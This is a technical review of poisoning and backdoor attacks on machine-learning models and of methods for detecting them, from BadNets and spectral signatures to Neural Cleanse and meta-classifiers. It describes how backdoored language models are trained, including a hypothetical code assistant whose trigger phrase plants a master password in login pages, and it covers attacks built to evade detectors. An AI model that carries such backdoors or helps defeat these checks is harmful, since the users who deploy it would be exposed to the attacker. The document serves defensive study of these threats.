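# Detecting poisoned datasets and pretrained models, and what a model reveals about how it was trained

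## What poisoning is and what an inspector has to work with

Poisoning a machine-learning model means altering its training data, or the training itself, so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The problem arises because most developers build on datasets or finished models made by strangers instead of training a large model from scratch. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing which model came from which. Someone who downloads one usually cannot tell whether anybody tampered with it.

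The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts poisoning by what the attacker wants. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy tests usually catch it. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning plants hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. Most detection research concerns backdoors, which many researchers call "trojans".

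There are few real cases of poisoning. NIST lists Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which Twitter users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016. It also lists mass emailing meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept learning from the public after release. None of these cases involved a backdoor in a downloaded model, so evidence about such backdoors comes almost entirely from models that researchers poisoned themselves.

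### Weights, fine-tunes and activations

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The developer shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and no single weight has a meaning that can be looked up.

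A base model is a model that someone trains further to make another, called a fine-tune. Fine-tuning usually needs only a small dataset, because the base model already handles language or images in general. A LoRA adapter is a fine-tune stored as small added matrices instead of a full new set of weights, so it takes little compute to train and is quick to share. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

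### A backdoored code assistant

Suppose a company downloads a model fine-tuned to write code. The model normally writes sound code, but when a request contains the phrase "for the harbour release", the login pages it writes also accept a master password that the attacker knows. The phrase is called the trigger, and the flawed login page is the payload.

Building such a backdoor takes no special skill. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored language models as a test set for detectors, and the same method works here. The attacker mixes three kinds of examples: requests with the phrase, answered with flawed code; the same requests without the phrase, answered with good code; and many ordinary requests with ordinary answers. The second kind hides the backdoor by training the model to leave the flaw out of login pages whenever the phrase is missing.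 Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the training mixture for the ToxScreen models.

The attack success rate is how often the payload appears when the input contains the trigger. If the company's assistant writes the flawed page on 190 of 200 requests that contain the phrase, the rate is 95%. Hughes and colleagues also measure how often the payload appears without the trigger. This comparison is needed to tell whether the trigger makes a difference. If the assistant writes flawed login pages 95% of the time with the phrase and 90% of the time without it, the phrase has little effect and the assistant is generally bad at writing login pages.

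A trigger can be a writing style, a topic or a reference to an event, as well as an odd string of words. Some ToxScreen models respond to a prompt written in Gen-Z slang, and others turn hostile whenever the conversation concerns a certain famous person, with no inserted phrase. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) mentions another kind, a reference to events after the model's training data ends. An inspector who tries every word in the dictionary, one at a time, could miss all of these.

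### Malicious code and malicious weights

A downloaded model can carry two dangers that people often confuse. One is ordinary malware. Many models come in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Loading the file executes those instructions, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* documentation shows how an attacker can add one that runs any program. Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware. It also lists the outside functions that a pickle file would call, without executing the file. Hugging Face warns that this is not foolproof, but the scanner at least has something definite to look for.

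Developers do not always heed the results of such scans. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them in use, across more than 5,000 repositories.

The code assistant would pass every one of these scans. Its file holds no hostile instruction, only weights, in the same format and the same quantity as an honest assistant's. Microsoft, which announced a scanner for backdoored language models in February 2026, draws the line in the same place: malware scanning deals with tampered code, while a backdoor is something the model has learned. Converting the file to safetensors, a newer format for storing weights, would remove the danger of hidden instructions and leave the harbour-release backdoor exactly as it was. (Some scanners do report "backdoors",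 but Nguyen and colleagues' database uses the word for alterations to a model's architecture, the layout of its computation, which a program can inspect as it inspects code.)

### The problem as CSET put it in 2021

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a brief published in June of that year by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, introduced the subject to policy readers. The "well" in the title refers to the free resources that machine-learning developers use: datasets, pretrained models, and the software libraries that handle both. Attackers had already targeted shared resources like these in ordinary software, and Lohn expected them to do the same in machine learning.

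The brief describes dataset attacks that vary in subtlety. An attacker can swap labels, for example by labeling a fighter jet as a passenger jet, which a careful reviewer may notice. In one experiment, researchers kept every label correct and changed pictures of frogs so slightly that people saw nothing wrong, but the trained model mistook planes for frogs.

Lohn judged pretrained models harder to check than data, and the reasoning has held up well. A model's publisher can withhold the training data, or supply a clean dataset and falsely claim to have trained the model on it. Lohn described this kind of poison as "easy to hide and hard to spot". An inspector could examine every example in the clean dataset, correctly find no poison, and still deploy a poisoned model.

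Lohn's recommendations include a government-backed repository of known-good data and models, and public competitions to detect tampering. Lohn found only one such competition for pretrained models, TrojAI, which was run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA and at the time used only very simple image models. Lohn acknowledges that nobody knew how serious the risk was.

### What the inspector holds

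The difficulty of detection depends heavily on what the inspector can access. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the early research, divides detection into finding corrupted training examples and flagging corrupted models. The second task divides further, according to how much of the model the inspector can see and what they can compare it with.

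| The inspector holds | What this allows | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | Looking for examples that differ from the rest, and removing them before training | A clean dataset clears a finished model only if the model really came from it |
| The weights alone | Running any input, recording activations, searching for triggers, computing statistics of the weights | Separating an attacker's change from everything else that training did |
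| The weights and a trusted base model | Subtracting one set of weights from the other, or comparing outputs, to isolate what the fine-tune changed | Most of the change is innocent, and a backdoor already in the base model cancels out |
| Only the ability to send queries | Sending prompts and studying the answers | The payload stays hidden unless some prompt happens to set it off |

Researchers disagree about which row is realistic. Hughes and colleagues think real auditors cannot count on having a trusted clean reference model. Petrowitsch and colleagues base their whole method on having one, because the base model is often public. Each view fits some inspectors. A company checking a hobbyist's fine-tune of a famous model can download the original in minutes, though it still has to trust whoever made the original. An auditor inside a laboratory, checking a model trained there from scratch,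 may have no reference model to compare it with.

The query-only position fits naturally where a company rents out access to a model and keeps the weights private. Microsoft's scanner, for example, cannot work there because it needs the model files. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) instead assigns the position to an ordinary person who has downloaded a model from a public repository, but that person has the weights and mainly lacks the tools and skill to analyse them.

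An inspector's prior knowledge matters as much as their access. The ToxScreen inspector knows which payload to look for, such as the model no longer refusing harmful requests, and can measure it directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the inspector knows neither the trigger nor the payload. The company with the code assistant can check a thousand login pages for a master password in a day, but checking for everything an attacker might want has no natural end. Other detectors require reference models, known to be clean or poisoned, to compare with the suspect model. NIST notes that one well-known detector of this type requires training thousands of them.

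### Three questions under one word

If inspection is this difficult, an alternative is to ask where the model came from, which is usually called its provenance. Provenance covers three questions, and the chances of answering them differ greatly.

There are good ways to check whether a file is the one its author published. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and with a sound hashing method any change to the file changes the fingerprint. A digital signature ties the file to whoever signed it. In 2021 Lohn criticized machine-learning libraries for generally skipping such checks or using a broken hashing method, and in 2026 Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of provenance verification in any of the recurring code patterns developers use to load flagged models. Hugging Face also notes in its documentation that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not that the file is safe,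 so the signature on the code assistant would be genuine even if its author were the attacker.

Hugging Face has an optional field where authors can name a model's parent, the model it was made from, but nobody verifies what they write. *modelDNA* cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the related question of how a model has been changed since its original release. The weights can help identify a parent, since a fine-tuned model tends to resemble the model it was made from.

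The hardest of the three questions, and the one that matters for the code assistant, is what the author trained it on. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a full answer would contain: the datasets and their versions, the training scripts, the software environment, the settings, the hardware and the logs, all signed and bound to the exact file. If no one made this record during training, there is no ordinary way to get it later. A programmer can often rebuild conventional software from its source and compare the result, but training involves enough randomness that a second run gives different weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the record made at the time is the only authoritative account. Without it, an inspector can only hope that the finished weights carry history features, which are measurable properties that show how someone trained the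 model, whatever its visible behaviour.

### Scores, false alarms and base rates

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold the user picks. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned models but also flags more clean ones, so a detection rate and its false positive rate describe the detector at only one threshold.

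Researchers therefore like to report ROC-AUC, which covers all thresholds at once. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned model above a random clean one. Take two poisoned models with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones with 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairings, the poisoned model wins three, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.0. (The name stands for the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, a plot of the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.)

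The measure does not depend on how common the condition is, as *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* (Yuan, Su and Zhu, 2015) notes of medical tests. This is a limitation, because how common the condition is greatly affects the user's experience.

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned ones with a false positive rate of 2%. Run it on 100,000 models. Of the 100 poisoned ones it flags 90. Of the 99,900 clean ones it flags 1,998. That makes 2,088 alarms, of which 90 are right, or about 4%. In one line:

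(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.043

Even detecting every poisoned model would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 5%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%. If the original detector were applied to all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face, it would wrongly flag about 58,000 models.

Computer security researchers have long known that when attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a small office network that logs a million events a day, about twenty of them from real break-ins. Even if a detector catches all twenty, its false positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty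 to start ignoring alarms if many more of them were false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that some still ignored base rates when interpreting their results.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and an alarm is more likely to be correct if the inspector already has a reason for suspicion. If the code assistant came from an unknown account with a copied name, and the company put the chance of poison at 1 in 10 before testing, an alarm from the same detector would raise that chance to 83%, and no alarm would lower it to about 1%.

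## First tests for poisoned datasets, 2017 to 2023

A team that trains its own model can at least look through the training data, which would have caught the best-known early backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took photographs of US road signs, added a small sticker to some of the stop signs, labelled those pictures as speed limit signs and trained a sign-reading model on the altered dataset. The model classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. On ordinary signs its average accuracy was 87% to 90%, depending on the sticker, against 90% for a clean model, so a test on ordinary photographs would have raised little suspicion. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

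The weakness of this attack is that the poisoned pictures have plainly wrong labels. Anyone who opened one would see a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) removed that weakness in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* by keeping every label correct, as in the frog example from Lohn's brief. The attacker picks one image in advance and makes the finished model misclassify it without a trigger. NIST would call this targeted poisoning.

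The researchers first retrained only the last layer of an existing model to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned picture among 1,801 was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. When they retrained every layer, the attack took about 50 poisoned pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time. The attacker needs no access to the labelling process and could leave the pictures online for a data-collecting program to find. Other researchers soon combined correct labels with a trigger. Poisoned text can look as harmless as the pictures.

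### Activation clustering

In November 2018 two groups published tests that examine how a trained model processes its training data. Both start from the observation that a poisoned sign-reader answers "speed limit" to a real speed limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. It detects the features of a speed limit sign in the first, and the features of a stop sign plus a sticker in the second. The two signs should therefore produce different activations late in the network, shortly before the answer. The activations that an example produces there are called its representation.

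Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a model on the suspect data, run every training example through it and record the representations. For each label, they compress each representation to ten numbers and use a standard algorithm to split the examples into two clusters.

The algorithm always produces two clusters, even when the data is clean, so the inspector has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable method was to leave a cluster out, train a new model on the rest, and see how it classified the excluded examples. When the cluster held poisoned handwritten digits, the new model classified 90% to 98% of them as the digit they actually showed. Comparing the sizes of the two clusters is quicker. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison split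 85 to 15.

With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering separated poisoned digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy. It made no mistakes on road signs, or on film reviews, where positive ones with a made-up signature had been labeled negative. An inspector can also check the clusters by eye, for example by seeing that one labeled "speed limit" contains stop signs with Post-it notes.

### Spectral signatures

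Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the clusters with a score for each example:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record their representations.
3. Subtract the average representation from each, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
4. Find the direction in which the centred points spread out most. In mathematical terms, this is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations.
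5. Measure how far each point lies along that direction, and square the result.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train a new model on what remains.

If R(xᵢ) is the representation of example i, R̄ is the average for the label and v is the direction from step 4, the score is:

scoreᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The method works because a group of poisoned examples far from the rest increases the spread of the data in that direction. The direction of greatest spread then points roughly towards the poisoned examples.

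Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and ten pictures have the label "speed limit". Four clean ones are at (1, 2), four more at (1, 4), and two poisoned ones at (6, 3). The average is (2, 3). Subtracting it from each point puts the clean pictures at (−1, −1) or (−1, 1) and the poisoned ones at (4, 0). The squares of the first number add up to 40 and those of the second to 8, so the points spread most along the first number. Each picture's score is the square of its first number, which is (−1)² = 1 for the clean pictures and 4² = 16 for the poisoned ones.

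The user must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples per label, and the method removes one and a half times that many. With a limit of two, it would remove three pictures here, both poisoned ones and a clean one.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In nine of the sixteen runs in their main results, one round of removal eliminated all the poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. In every run, the model trained after the removal gave the attacker's answer at a rate within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

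Both groups also tried their methods on the raw pictures, without a trained model, and got poor results. Chen and colleagues reached only 58.6% accuracy on the digits with 10% poison. Training on the poison makes it detectable, because the model learns to amplify any feature that predicts the label. The inspector therefore has to train a poisoned model before finding the poison in the data.

### When the poison does not stand apart

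Both tests assume that poisoned and clean examples with the same label end up in different parts of the model's representation. This is known as the separability assumption. Tran and colleagues proved that their method works if the gap is large enough:

(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the share of poisoned examples and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At 5% poison, the formula requires the two groups' averages to be about 11σ apart, and at 1%, about 24σ. The constant 6 was chosen for convenience and the method can succeed with smaller gaps, but the required gap grows as poison becomes rarer.

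In the example above, the method fails if the two poisoned pictures are closer to the clean ones, at (2, 3) instead of (6, 3). The points then vary most in the second number, where the clean pictures differ from one another. Every clean picture scores 1 and both poisoned ones score 0, so the method removes three clean pictures and keeps both poisoned ones.

In 2018 Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controlled only the data to cause this, though they called for further work. Counterexamples soon appeared. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that in one test, spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even though the experimenters specified which class was poisoned and allowed the method to flag 135 images to find 100. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a simpler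 case, in which the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10 and the two groups do not separate well enough for clustering.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence. It introduces two attacks built to defeat such tests and reports what share of 150 mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-10 each test removed. SPECTRE, in the last row, is a stronger successor to spectral signatures.

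| Test | BadNets sticker | Faint image blended over the picture | First new attack | Second new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 54% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96% | 7% | 0% |

After the supposed clean-up and retraining, the first new attack still worked on at least 62% of inputs with the trigger, and the second on at least 93%. Activation clustering also missed all the poisoned images from the blended-image attack, which dates from 2017 and was not designed to evade it. On an unpoisoned dataset, spectral signatures discarded 15% of the pictures, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

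When Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled pictures in their new attacks towards 1,000, the tests began to detect them again. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that attackers face a general dilemma, because more poison makes a backdoor easier to detect and less makes it easier to remove. They repaired finished models by training them further on a set of trusted pictures equal to 1% of the training data. On CIFAR-10 this worked against every attack they tried, including both of Qi and colleagues', and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. So a team that can obtain some trusted data may not need to find the poison. Lukas and Kerschbaum also found that attackers who can change the model's weights directly are more dangerous, and anyone who publishes a finished model can do that.

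Work on dataset tests has continued. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the 2018 method to models that write or analyse code, where backdoor attacks succeeded 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues point out that spectral signatures require the user to know roughly how much poison there is, and that the older tests only suit models that sort inputs into classes. Their test tracks the model's error on each example during training and checks whether it rises and falls in an unusual rhythm. It found at least 95.52% of the poison in every experiment and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean examples. In a dataset of 50,000 pictures, that false positive rate means discarding about 300 good ones, which hardly matters, though the same rate would be a problem for someone scanning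 millions of models.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic objection to the earlier tests, which treat poison as foreign to the data. It argues that a trigger is just a feature that predicts a label, and that ordinary data contains many such features.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. The trained model became more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, so it is unclear why a detector should flag them. An attacker may not need to change the data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that deer antlers have a similar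 effect on CIFAR-10 models. Older tests also have trouble with these natural trojans. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained images with natural triggers.

Nobody can tell from the data alone whether somebody put the hats there on purpose. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is not a well-defined task without assumptions about the data or the attack. Every detector makes some assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. Someone who knows more, such as what clean data of this kind looks like or who supplied each picture, may still be able to detect a backdoor.

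The assumption they propose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let g(k) be how firmly, on average, a model gives the labelled answer for an unseen example with the feature, after training on exactly k examples that have it. The strength is the gain from one more such example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a good deal with that breed, while one more photograph containing grass changes almost nothing. If p training examples contain the trigger and each model trains on a random share α of the data, the assumption is that for some margin δ above zero:

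s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_other(αp)

This must hold for every other feature that also occurs in p examples. The argument is that a backdoor has to be strong to work. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to worry about the planted one first.

The detector based on this idea takes a lot of compute. The researchers trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much including each training picture changed the models' predictions on every other picture. Each extra picture with the trigger raises a model's confidence on the other poisoned pictures. The detector searches for groups of pictures that reinforce one another in this way, scores each picture by how often it appears in them, and removes the 10% with the highest scores.

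In one test, 1.5% of the training pictures had a trigger and a false label, and the trained model classified 20% of test pictures with the trigger correctly. Activation clustering left that figure at 20%, spectral signatures raised it to 31%, and the new detector raised it to 85%, the same as on pictures without the trigger. Across all eight tests, the new detector reached 83% to 85% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by roughly two to three percentage points. Spectral signatures did much better on some of the correctly labelled poison, and an earlier method by Jin, Sun and Rinard matched the new detector in most of the tests with a smaller loss of accuracy.

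The strongest-feature assumption can fail too. In a test with 5% poison, half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned pictures that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, but a real defender would not have this information. The detector also removes the highest-scoring 10% of pictures whether or not an attack has occurred, so somebody still has to judge whether the pattern it found is a planted trigger, such as a sticker, or a natural feature, such as a hat.

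### Testing data by source

Records of where each example came from can supply some of the missing information. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, a 2017 IBM paper by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, groups the training data by source and trains the model twice for each group, once with it and once without. If the model does better on trusted test data without the group, the method discards the whole group. Judging a source's data together makes a small harmful effect easier to see and takes far fewer training runs than testing every example separately.

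A second version works without trusted data. It sets aside part of each source's data for testing, then evaluates each source by removing it from both the training and test data. Removing a bad source from the training data alone can make it look helpful, because its poisoned test examples then count as errors. In a small simulation, removing the poison from the training data alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, while removing it from both raised accuracy to 93%.

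The approach works only if the attacker cannot forge the source records and controls only some of the sources. Sensor networks can meet both conditions if they record which device and firmware version produced each reading. Card payments can too, since a fraudster may lie about a purchase but cannot choose which account it appears on. Twitter accounts are a weaker case because people can hack them or open new ones. Text or pictures copied from the web without a record of who posted each item do not meet the first condition.

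Baracaldo and colleagues simulated networks in which some devices sent only poisoned data. With 50 data points per device and 30% of the devices compromised, filtering raised accuracy from 50% to 73%; perfect detection would have raised it to 93%. With 10% compromised, filtering lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%, and with 70% compromised, it made little difference. A device that mixed poisoned data with plenty of good data would presumably be harder to catch, but they did not test that.

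A more serious problem is that the method looks for data that lowers accuracy, while a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. Three of the paper's four authors later worked on activation clustering with Chen and colleagues, and the group wrote that methods of this kind do not apply to backdoors because the inspector has no test inputs that contain the trigger. They added that so much retraining was impractical for deep networks. The 2017 experiments had used support vector machines, which are much smaller and train quickly.

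## First tests for finished models, 2019 to 2020

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need the training examples, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has. A poisoned dataset may not even exist. In 2018 researchers showed how to generate artificial training data from a clean finished model, add a trigger to it and retrain the model, without the original data. IARPA's TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because inspectors so often lack the training data, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

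Any poison is somewhere in the training data, but an inspector who has only the model must come up with an input containing the trigger, and there are far too many candidates to try. A 4-by-4 patch fits into a 32-by-32 picture in 841 places and can have 65,536 patterns in pure black and white, which makes about 55 million possible triggers. Allowing colours, other shapes or other sizes adds many more.

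### Neural Cleanse

In the 2019 paper *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed trigger inversion, which means working backwards from a model's output to find an input that makes the model behave as if a trigger were present. The method relies on the shortcut that a backdoor creates. To make a clean sign-reading model classify every picture as a speed limit sign, someone would have to repaint a large part of each picture. But if an attacker has trained the model to respond to a sticker, a change the size of the sticker is enough.

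The method needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean pictures. It describes a possible trigger with two grids of numbers. The pattern Δ holds the trigger's colours. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the original pixel alone and 1 replaces it completely. Applying the trigger to a picture x gives:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise, over the clean pictures:

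ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output on the altered picture, and ℓ is the error, which is small when that output is class t. The size penalty |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels that the trigger covers. Without it, the search could cover the whole picture with a speed limit sign. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty, and the program keeps adjusting it so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to class t.

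The search works like training, except that the program adjusts the mask and pattern instead of the weights.

This produces one trigger size for each class. The remaining task is to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small, for which Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). It is the median distance of the sizes from their own median, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The anomaly index of a class with size s is:

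index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the trigger sizes are normally distributed. The method flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

Suppose a model reads handwritten digits, and the search finds these trigger sizes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
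| Trigger size | 62 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 12 | 66 | 74 | 59 | 78 | 68 |
| Distance from the median | 5 | 3 | 12 | 14 | 55 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The median size is 67 and the median distance is 7.5, so the bottom of the fraction is 11.1. Class 4 has an index of 55 / 11.1, or 4.9, and the method flags it. The next smallest trigger, for class 2, has an index of only 1.1.

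Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned models. One recognised digits, one recognised 43 kinds of road sign, and four recognised faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The method found the attacker's target class every time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a face model that recognises 1,283 people, and one in another face model.

These are good results from a small test. Two of the poisoned models shared a clean original, so there were only five clean models. A detector that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still correctly clear all five about 13% of the time.

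The recovered triggers did not always match the planted ones. In the digit model, the attacker's trigger covered 16 pixels and the recovered one 12, in the same corner. In one of the face models, which the inventors of the 2018 attack had supplied, the recovered trigger was less than a tenth of the size of the original and in a different place, but it still worked. A recovered trigger can help repair a model whether or not it matches the planted one. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each model on clean pictures, adding the recovered trigger to some of them but keeping the correct labels. The attack success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%.

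### Large triggers, several targets and too few classes

Neural Cleanse works only if the trigger is small compared with the changes that clean classes need. If class 4 in the example had needed a change of 50 instead of 12, its index would have been 1.5 and the model would have passed. When Wang and colleagues tested real models, the method missed white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, in the road sign model. In the face model with 1,283 people, it detected triggers covering up to 39% of the picture.

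An attacker can also plant several backdoors. The median is a useful standard only while most classes are clean, and detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 road sign classes had their own triggers. Those classes still needed smaller changes than the clean ones, so a person looking at the sizes might have noticed them.

Other attacks remove the shortcut that the method looks for. A trigger might make a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Wang and colleagues caught one such backdoor in a digit model by searching each pair of classes separately, but for 43 types of road sign that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. A trigger might also make the model label every picture as the next class, a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5, so that the pictures don't all end up in a single class.

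The comparison doesn't work with only two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, because both sizes are always equally far from their median. Both therefore have an index of 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of them is. With many classes the comparison works but is slow. The full search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 people and could take up to 17 days for the largest face models. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early and finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones.

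Finding a small trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues report that natural trojans, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet models, caused many false alarms in trigger inversion.

### Learning from reference models

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, avoided the search for a trigger. They trained a classifier that takes a description of a model as its input and predicts whether the model is poisoned. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, has five steps:

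1. Train 2,048 clean reference models and 2,048 poisoned ones for the same task as the suspect. Give each poisoned model a random trigger, with its own shape, position, pattern and transparency, and a random target class.
2. Create ten queries, which start as random noise.
3. Run every reference model on the ten queries and join its outputs into one list. A model with ten classes gives ten numbers per query, so its list has 100 numbers.
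4. Train a small neural network to tell from these lists which models are poisoned. Adjust the queries at the same time, in whatever direction reduces the network's errors.
5. Run the suspect model on the final queries and give its list to the network.

If R(fᵢ) is the list from reference model i, and bᵢ is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one, step 4 minimises the total error

Σ L(META(R(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ)

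over both the queries and the network's weights θ. L measures how far the network's prediction is from the truth. Adjusting the queries is important because clean and poisoned models give similar outputs on most inputs. Without it, the ROC-AUC fell by as much as 30%.

For images and audio, this method only needs to query the model, as long as the model returns a score for every class. Xu and colleagues tested it on 256 clean models per task and 256 poisoned models for each main type of attack, and compared it with their own version of Neural Cleanse. The table lists some of the ROC-AUC values.

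| Task and trigger | Neural Cleanse | Meta Neural Trojan Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, small patch | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Digits, faint pattern over the whole picture | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern over the whole picture | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Spoken commands, short added sound | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Digits, every class shifted to the next | 0.51 | 1.00 |
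| CIFAR-10, every class shifted to the next | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews, inserted phrase | Cannot be used | 0.89 |

Neural Cleanse's failure on shifted classes follows from how it works, but its near-chance results on ordinary CIFAR-10 backdoors are harder to interpret. The CIFAR-10 models were only about 60% accurate, and a weak model may be easy to push into any class, which would hide the backdoor's shortcut. Trigger inversion also needs careful tuning, as Reese and colleagues note, so other settings might have worked better.

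Training the reference models for the digit task took about 14 hours. Checking a model then took about 3 milliseconds, against 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse, so the method saves time overall after roughly 860 models. It would suit a website that screens many models for one task better than a company with a single download to check.

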